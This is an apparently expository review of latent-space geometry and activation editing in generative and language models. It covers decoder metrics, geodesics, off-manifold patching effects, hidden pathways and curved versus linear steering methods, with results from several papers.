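Measuring length in the decoded images removes the dependence on the arrangement. With $J$ the decoder's Jacobian, a small step $\delta$ in the code moves the image by $J\delta$, whose squared length is $\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta$. The matrix $J^\top J$ is the metric, and the length of a whole path $z(t)$ is

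$$L = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot z^\top J^\top J\,\dot z}\;dt$$

A geodesic is a path that no small change can shorten. For PCA, $J^\top J$ is the identity everywhere, so geodesics are straight lines, which decode to the same pixel blends as before.

The metric can also fail for nonlinear decoders, because it depends on how they behave away from the data. Suppose the codes lie on the unit circle and the decoder preserves distances inside it. The straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ then has length 1.41 and the arc through the data has length 1.57, so the shortest path leaves the data. The decoder would have to stretch the empty interior by more than 11% to make the arc shorter.

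Hauberg computed geodesics for points on a circle embedded in 1,000 dimensions, using kernel regression instead of a neural network as the decoder. When the decoder's output approached a constant away from the data, moving through those empty regions added almost no length to a path, so geodesics used them as "teleports", in Hauberg's term. When the decoder extrapolated linearly, geodesics were almost straight. They followed the circle only when the decoder was probabilistic and its uncertainty counted towards the length.

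*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports that geodesics were close to straight lines in VAEs trained on CelebA and SVHN, and concludes that the learned surfaces have little curvature. Low curvature might explain why simple traversals of faces often look plausible. But a decoder that extrapolates smoothly across gaps in the data would also give nearly straight geodesics, and a calculation that uses only the decoder cannot distinguish the two explanations.

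Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, add the decoder's uncertainty to the metric. In some VAEs the decoder also outputs a standard deviation for each pixel. If $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of its mean and standard deviation, the expected metric is

$$J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

Ordinary networks estimate the standard deviation poorly where they have no data, so Arvanitidis and colleagues designed one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the centres of clusters of codes. Their geodesics avoid empty regions largely because of this design, so they resemble density-aware paths. The distances were still useful for clustering. On three sets of three handwritten digits, k-means recovered the digits with F-measures (a score that combines precision and recall) of 78%, 78% and 65% using straight-line distances, and 94%, 90% and 81% using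 geodesic distances.

Geodesics also take much more computation than straight lines. *Short and Straight* (Kelshaw and Magri, 2023) compared two ways of finding them in an autoencoder with two latents. Training a neural network to represent the shortest curve produced plausible-looking paths, but the training tended to get stuck and the paths were not valid geodesics. Integrating the geodesic equation in 1,000 steps produced a valid geodesic, though this method cannot guarantee that no shorter path exists.

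Recent papers try to improve both the solvers and the metric. *Finding geodesics with the Deep Ritz method* (2025) trains a neural solver for paths between shapes. *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models* (2025) adds a force that pushes geodesics towards likely data, and shows that the resulting paths are no longer geodesics of a metric. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) learns to project codes back onto the region that real codes occupy. Fewer body parts passed through each other along its paths between human poses than along straight lines, partly because its training excluded shapes that intersect themselves. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a similar metric to steer language models along curves.

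### Checking a traversal

A researcher who wants to interpret a traversal can run four checks, using held-out inputs to decide what counts as normal:

1. Start from the codes of real inputs. For each step, compare the code's length and its distance to the nearest training code with the same quantities for held-out codes.
2. Decode each step, encode the result and measure how far the code has moved. Compare this with the movement for held-out codes.
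3. Repeat the traversal along principal components of the codes and of the pixels.
4. Repeat it along random directions, with steps that change the image by the same amount.

The first check needs both length and nearest-neighbour distance, because distance alone misses midpoints that are too short. With 100 latents, two independent codes are about 14.1 apart, but the midpoint of two codes is only about 12.2 from any other code. The midpoint therefore appears closer to the data than a real code does, and only its length of 7.1 shows the problem. Both measurements should leave out latents that have collapsed to the prior, since the decoder ignores them.

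A large movement in the second check suggests that the step has left the data, but a small one is only weak evidence that the step lies on the data. This is because PCA codes never move, as the previous section showed, and the method of Oring and colleagues trains the autoencoder to keep this movement small.

The last two checks compare the chosen direction with random directions and with principal components. If random directions give equally smooth sequences, smoothness is not evidence that the chosen direction is meaningful. If a principal component changes the same attribute just as cleanly, the learned latent adds little. People who name the changes should not know which kind of direction produced them.

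In *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues compared methods for changing the hairstyle or facial geometry of generated faces while preserving identity. Random directions did worst. Recomputing the direction at every step, which bends the path, preserved identity better than following a straight line. But on pictures of living rooms, artefacts became more noticeable with all the methods as they moved further from the starting image.

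Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, did not compare their method with a linear baseline such as PCA. They searched the latent spaces of a VAE and an image generator trained on chest scans for directions that a second network could tell apart. For the VAE, that network identified the direction with 97.9% to 99.5% accuracy across settings, but it could have relied on a consistent artefact as easily as on anatomy. One of the researchers, who had no training in reading medical images, then named the directions by eye. Both models yielded the same eight, including width, height, rotation and vertical position, which is some evidence that the directions reflect the scans. Several of these change large parts of the image, so PCA might have found them too.

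## Off-manifold effects when network activations are edited

When researchers edit a language model's activations, the later layers act as the decoder. They produce an output for any vector, including vectors that no input text would produce. An edit that yields the expected answer shows that the later layers can produce that answer from the edited vector, but not that they normally produce it that way.

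Linear directions carry this risk as much as learned ones, because adding a large enough multiple of any fixed vector moves an activation outside its natural range. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

### How far edits move activations

Patching replaces part of one input's activation with the same part of another's, and the result can fall outside the data simply because of the data's shape. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues proved that the only convex regions that contain the result of every such patch are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate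 axes.

They then measured the divergence between edited and natural activations in Llama-based language models for three kinds of edit: adding a difference in means (mean-difference patching), replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS rotates the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swap changes the model's answer in the intended way.

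Grant and colleagues mainly measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. Their baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations. All three edits exceeded this baseline, including mean-difference patching and DAS, which often produce the intended answer. A high success rate is therefore not evidence that an edit kept activations within the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues also stress that divergence alone does not invalidate a method.

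### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Later layers may ignore the part of an edit that left the data. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and adding $v$ changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They give a second example, a variable that affects the output only through its sign. Replacing a value of 5 with 2 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

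They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway (a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive) or changes behaviour in contexts the researcher has not tested. To illustrate the first problem, they built a circuit that sums three ReLU units into a score, with a positive score meaning class A. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference in means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The last row of the table shows the result of applying their circuit to the average of class A.

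| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, edited: $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, edited: $(0.5,0.5,1,0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A: $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

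Adding the difference in means turns both class-B activations into class A. In the first case, the edit works entirely through unit 3, a hidden pathway that is inactive on all four natural activations. In the second, it works through unit 1, which is also active on a natural class-A activation.

Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears when they project the edited activation back onto the region between the class-A activations, and they take this to confirm that divergence caused the effect. However, both edited activations project to the average of class A, the only point between the two class-A activations where the score is 0. The projection also removes the success that used unit 1, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

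An extended version of the circuit adds a context value and a third answer, class C, to show how an edit can have a delayed effect. Natural activations give class C only when the context value is above 1.25, but the first edited activation gives it whenever the value is above 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts below 0.75 would see class A every time and miss the change.

Whether a hidden pathway matters depends on what the edit is used for. Someone steering a model may not care which units produce the result, as long as it holds in every relevant context. But an edit that works through unit 3 is not evidence of how the model normally reaches its answer.

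### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrated a related problem in 2023. A patch along one direction can succeed by combining a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but does not affect the output, with a dormant one, which affects the output but never varies on natural inputs.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0, but would change the output if it were not. The model computes its real answer from other coordinates. Now patch along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, from an input with the concept to one without. The two inputs differ by $\sqrt2$ along this direction, so the patched activation is

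$$(-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1)$$

The patch raises the second coordinate from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Patching either coordinate alone would have no effect, because later layers ignore the first and the second is 0 in both inputs. The result makes it look as though the model computes its answer from the patched direction.

DAS could learn such a direction because its training rewards any rotation that changes the answer. The second entry of a difference in means would be 0, and PCA would also give zero weight to a coordinate with no variance. These simple methods therefore avoid this version of the illusion, although the previous example shows that a mean difference can still activate a silent unit.

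Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that such constructions may be uncommon in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites the reply and connects it to another explanation for surprising patches: a concept's genuine signal may extend beyond the few directions where researchers expect to find it. A patch outside those directions could then succeed through the model's normal computation.

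### Planted pathways

Liu and Chen tested how well researchers can detect hidden pathways by planting some in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest version, they added units of the form

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u\cdot x$ on any test prompt. The units are therefore silent on every prompt, but an edit that pushes $x$ far enough along $u$ activates them. In other versions, the pathway drives existing neurons.

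The tasks were to choose a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") and to choose "he" or "she". After each successful edit, Liu and Chen switched the planted pathway off. If the answer changed back, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

They then tested whether various scores could identify these cases without access to the switch. One score was the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one. For another, they clamped every later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. For a third, they first projected the later activations onto nearby natural ones. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across models and tasks, counting only successful edits.

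| Score | Pathway pushes neurons out of range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Misleading edits tended to be closer to the data than genuine ones, so using distance from the data to tell them apart is often worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, whereas an edit that works through the normal mechanism often needs to be larger. Researchers therefore cannot assume an edit is genuine just because it stayed near the data.

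Clamping scores high in the first column partly by definition, because clamping a silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success. The second column is the more informative test because each neuron there has an ordinary value and only the combination is unusual. Projection helped on several models and tasks, but no method worked reliably on all of them.

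### Trained edits and unmodified models

DAS often used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their margin from the pathways. On verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in some GPT-2 tests to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen also ran a version of DAS that could not use the site's 32 leading principal components or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. It still succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways.

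These figures show what an optimiser will do if an easy shortcut exists, but not how often shortcuts exist. To estimate that, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful full patches, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS edits depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. For mean-difference edits, the proportion was at most 0.2%, even though these edits were up to five times as long as the mean difference itself.

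The result is reassuring only about pathways that push neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, where some successes came from the wrong mechanism, the same test caught 80–94% of such successes when they pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when they kept every neuron in range.

Restricted DAS in unmodified models gives some support to the reply by Wu and others. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, when only the first principal component and the usual DAS direction were excluded. The test flagged none of the 2,232 successes, so the genuine signal probably extends to other directions. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement. Liu and Chen treat these as possible cases of wrong mechanisms, since later layers can compensate for clamping and distort the result.

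### Training edits to stay close

One way to reduce divergence is to penalise it while training the edit. Grant and colleagues used a counterfactual latent loss. For each edit, they collect natural activations in which every variable already has the value that the edit is meant to give it, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The loss pulls the edited activation $\hat h$ towards the target in both position and direction:

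$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\|\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{\text{CL}}\|}$$

Adding the auxiliary loss to the DAS loss with a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues applied the auxiliary loss only to the coordinates that DAS had linked to a variable. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Rotations trained this way also transferred better to a group of classes held out of training.

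The method needs labels for the variables, and its target is an average. In the constructed circuit, the score is exactly 0 at the average of class A, so moving an edit towards an average can also take it away from the natural mechanism. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it.

Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in the layers after the edit. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But restricted DAS succeeded less often with the penalty, and at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still relied on the planted pathways.

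### Following a curve instead of a line

If activations lie on a curve, a path that follows the curve might avoid the problem. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of a straight line between neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, close to the circle, but the midpoint between days three apart is only 0.22 from the centre, where the activation resembles no particular day.

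Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with similar ones for months, letters and ages. They chose these tasks because the answers have a known cyclic or sequential order. Their method has three steps:

1. Average the activations for each correct answer, in a space of 64 principal components.
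2. Fit a smooth curve, called a spline, through the averages in their known order.
3. Steer by replacing the activation with successive points on the curve.

The linear baseline uses points on the straight line between the same two averages. Probability often jumped between distant answers along this line, but it moved through the days in order along the spline.

To measure this, they fitted a second curve to the model's natural output probabilities. At each step they computed the distance from the steered output $p$ to the nearest natural output $q$ on that curve:

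$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

Averaging this over the path gives an energy, which is lower when the outputs look more natural. The spline reduced the energy by a factor of about 2.8.

They also worked in the opposite direction with a pullback method, which starts with a path through natural outputs and searches for activations that produce it. The resulting paths resembled the spline more than straight lines did, with $R^2$ values of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, 0.75 against 0.32 for months, 0.78 against 0.23 for letters and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's outputs and is not just a pattern in the activations. But the search covered only 32 principal components of natural activations, which already limited how far it could stray from them.

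A path that passes through every answer in between has lower energy. The spline and the straight line end at the same average, so someone who only wants the model to answer "Friday" gets the same result from both.

### A learned curve and an unequal comparison

The spline needs a label for every answer and the order of the answers. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both requirements with GAGA, a geometry-aware generative autoencoder. Its encoder maps activations to codes so that distances between codes match differences between the model's output probabilities. The length of a path is measured by how much its codes change, much as the decoder metric in the previous section measures length by how much an image changes. The method still needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but no label for each prompt.

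They used the same four tasks, again chosen for their known order, and the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The table gives the energies for two tests, the first from Wurgaft and colleagues and the second from Oozeer and colleagues. The absolute values differ greatly between the tests, so only comparisons within a test are meaningful.

| Task | Line, first test | Spline, first test | Line, second test | Spline, second test | GAGA, second test |
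|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

GAGA's paths were 12 times as natural as the straight line on weekdays and 2.4 times as natural on months, but less natural on letters and ages. The spline hardly differed from the straight line in the second test. Neither baseline steered the model much on weekdays in that test, since a weekday was the model's most likely answer at under 5% of the steps. The test is therefore a poor replication of the first, and not strong evidence against the spline. It also shows a weakness of the energy, which can be low for an edit that barely changes the output.

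The comparison is also unequal because GAGA replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the line and the spline changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the original prompt's activation. At the end of the path, the correct weekday had a probability of 0.20 with GAGA and 0.05 with the baselines. The shape of the path cannot explain this difference, because the final output depends only on where the path ends. A straight line through all 4,096 dimensions to the same average would reach the same probability as GAGA.

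In 22 runs on weekdays and months, with different training targets and weights, encoders trained on the 64 principal components always gave energies within 0.001 of the straight line's. Oozeer and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from combining the full activation space with training on outputs. Without a straight line in the full space as a control, one cannot tell how much the learned curve contributed.

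They checked the encoder against the exact metric, which measures a path's length by how much the model's output changes along it. On weekdays, the two paths differed on average by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This could mean that the encoder approximates the metric very well, or that both paths stayed close to a straight line.

### Steering a distribution of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task that let them vary a concept continuously. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long sequences of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. When they varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, the activations formed a curve.

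Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Moving along the straight line towards the average activation for 700 shifted the mean but widened the predictions considerably. Following a spline through the average activations kept the spread closer to 100. They show the difference only in plots, so its size is unclear.

Straight-line interpolation could have worked here because the activations came from the last layer. The model turns these activations into a score for each number by rescaling them and applying a linear map. Without the rescaling, the midpoint of two activations would give the average of their log-probabilities. If the two predictions were exactly normal, with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100, the midpoint would give a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. The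 widening must therefore come from the rescaling or from predictions that are not exactly normal.

Linear probes still detected the mean well, with accuracies from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. But a probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 worked poorly on more distant pairs, and steering along the difference between two probes also distorted the predictions. Changing the probe direction gradually along the path preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500. So a concept can be easy to detect linearly at every point on a path even when no single direction is right for all of it.

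### Kernel steering

The concepts in *Curveball Steering* have no such known order. The paper uses a decoder-based metric to estimate curvature, but steers with kernel PCA, which amounts to running PCA on the coordinates and their products. This can straighten a curve. For example, points on the circle $x^2+y^2=1$ lie on a straight line when plotted by $x^2$ and $y^2$. The method moves an activation from one class average towards the other in the expanded space, maps it back approximately, and restores the part of the original activation that the map missed.

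In a synthetic test, two classes lay on patches of a sphere with radius $10/\kappa$, which was mapped into 512 dimensions by a random linear map. Linear steering and the kernel method performed similarly for curvatures $\kappa$ below 2, but linear steering deteriorated badly above about 8. Across all curvatures and steering strengths, the kernel method came at least as close to the target class as linear steering in 72.9% of conditions. The threshold of 8 does not apply to language models in general, because it depends on the length of the steering step. At $\kappa=8$ the sphere has a radius of 1.25 before the random map, while the steering strength went up to 20.

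The evidence that real activations are curved is also weaker than it looks. The paper takes the shortest curved path between two codes, divides its length in activation space by the straight-line distance between the codes, and treats ratios other than 1 as a sign of curvature. But a linear decoder that multiplied every code by 5 would give a ratio of 5 without any curvature.

The tests on language models covered four behaviours, such as seeking power, and four tones, such as rudeness. The table averages the published results. It shows behaviour scores as changes in the probability of choosing the matching answer, in percentage points, and tone scores as changes in a language model's rating out of 100.

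| Model and test | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, behaviours | 16.5 | 29.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, behaviours | 2.0 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tones | 49.4 | 27.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, tones | 80.3 | 91.3 |

The kernel method scored higher in 10 of the 16 individual comparisons and tied in one. Its lead on Phi's behaviours comes mostly from corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, where it scored 93.4 and linear steering scored 2.1. On Llama, linear steering was far better at producing rudeness, scoring 85.7 to the kernel method's 26.1. These results are too mixed to show that curved steering is better in general.

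### The case for straight lines

Computing a difference in means only requires averaging two groups of examples. Earlier steering work used 200 to 300 examples per behaviour, whereas *Curveball Steering* generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations and applies its kernel map at every generated token. GAGA trained on about 1,000 prompts per task and took around 30 seconds to compute a path for the weekdays task. These requirements are modest for a research project, but the methods also have more settings to tune and more ways to overfit.

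Short steps also stay near a curve. If activations lie on a circle of radius $R$, a straight step of length $s$ along the tangent ends at a distance

$$\sqrt{R^2+s^2}-R \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

from it. With a radius of 10, a step of 1 leaves the circle by 0.05 and a step of 5 leaves it by 1.18. Making the step five times as long increases the error about 24 times. The synthetic results at low curvature fit this, and so does the rarity of out-of-range activity after mean-difference edits in unmodified models.

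When steering along a straight line fails, the cause may be a poor choice of direction rather than the lack of a curved path. In AxBench, a single straight direction trained on the model's output steered much better than a difference in means. A fair test of a curved method should therefore compare it with the best straight direction that the same data and training effort can produce.

For ordered concepts such as the days of the week, an obvious baseline is a chain of straight lines from the average activation for Monday to the average for Tuesday, and so on. It uses the same labels and order as the spline of Wurgaft and colleagues, who compared the spline only with a single straight line between the two ends. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the chain would always stay within 10% of the radius from the circle.

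The same averages show whether a curve is worth fitting. If the differences between successive averages all point the same way, one direction is enough. On the weekday circle, each difference is at 51° to the one before. This test doesn't work for a yes-or-no concept, which has only two averages and therefore only one difference.
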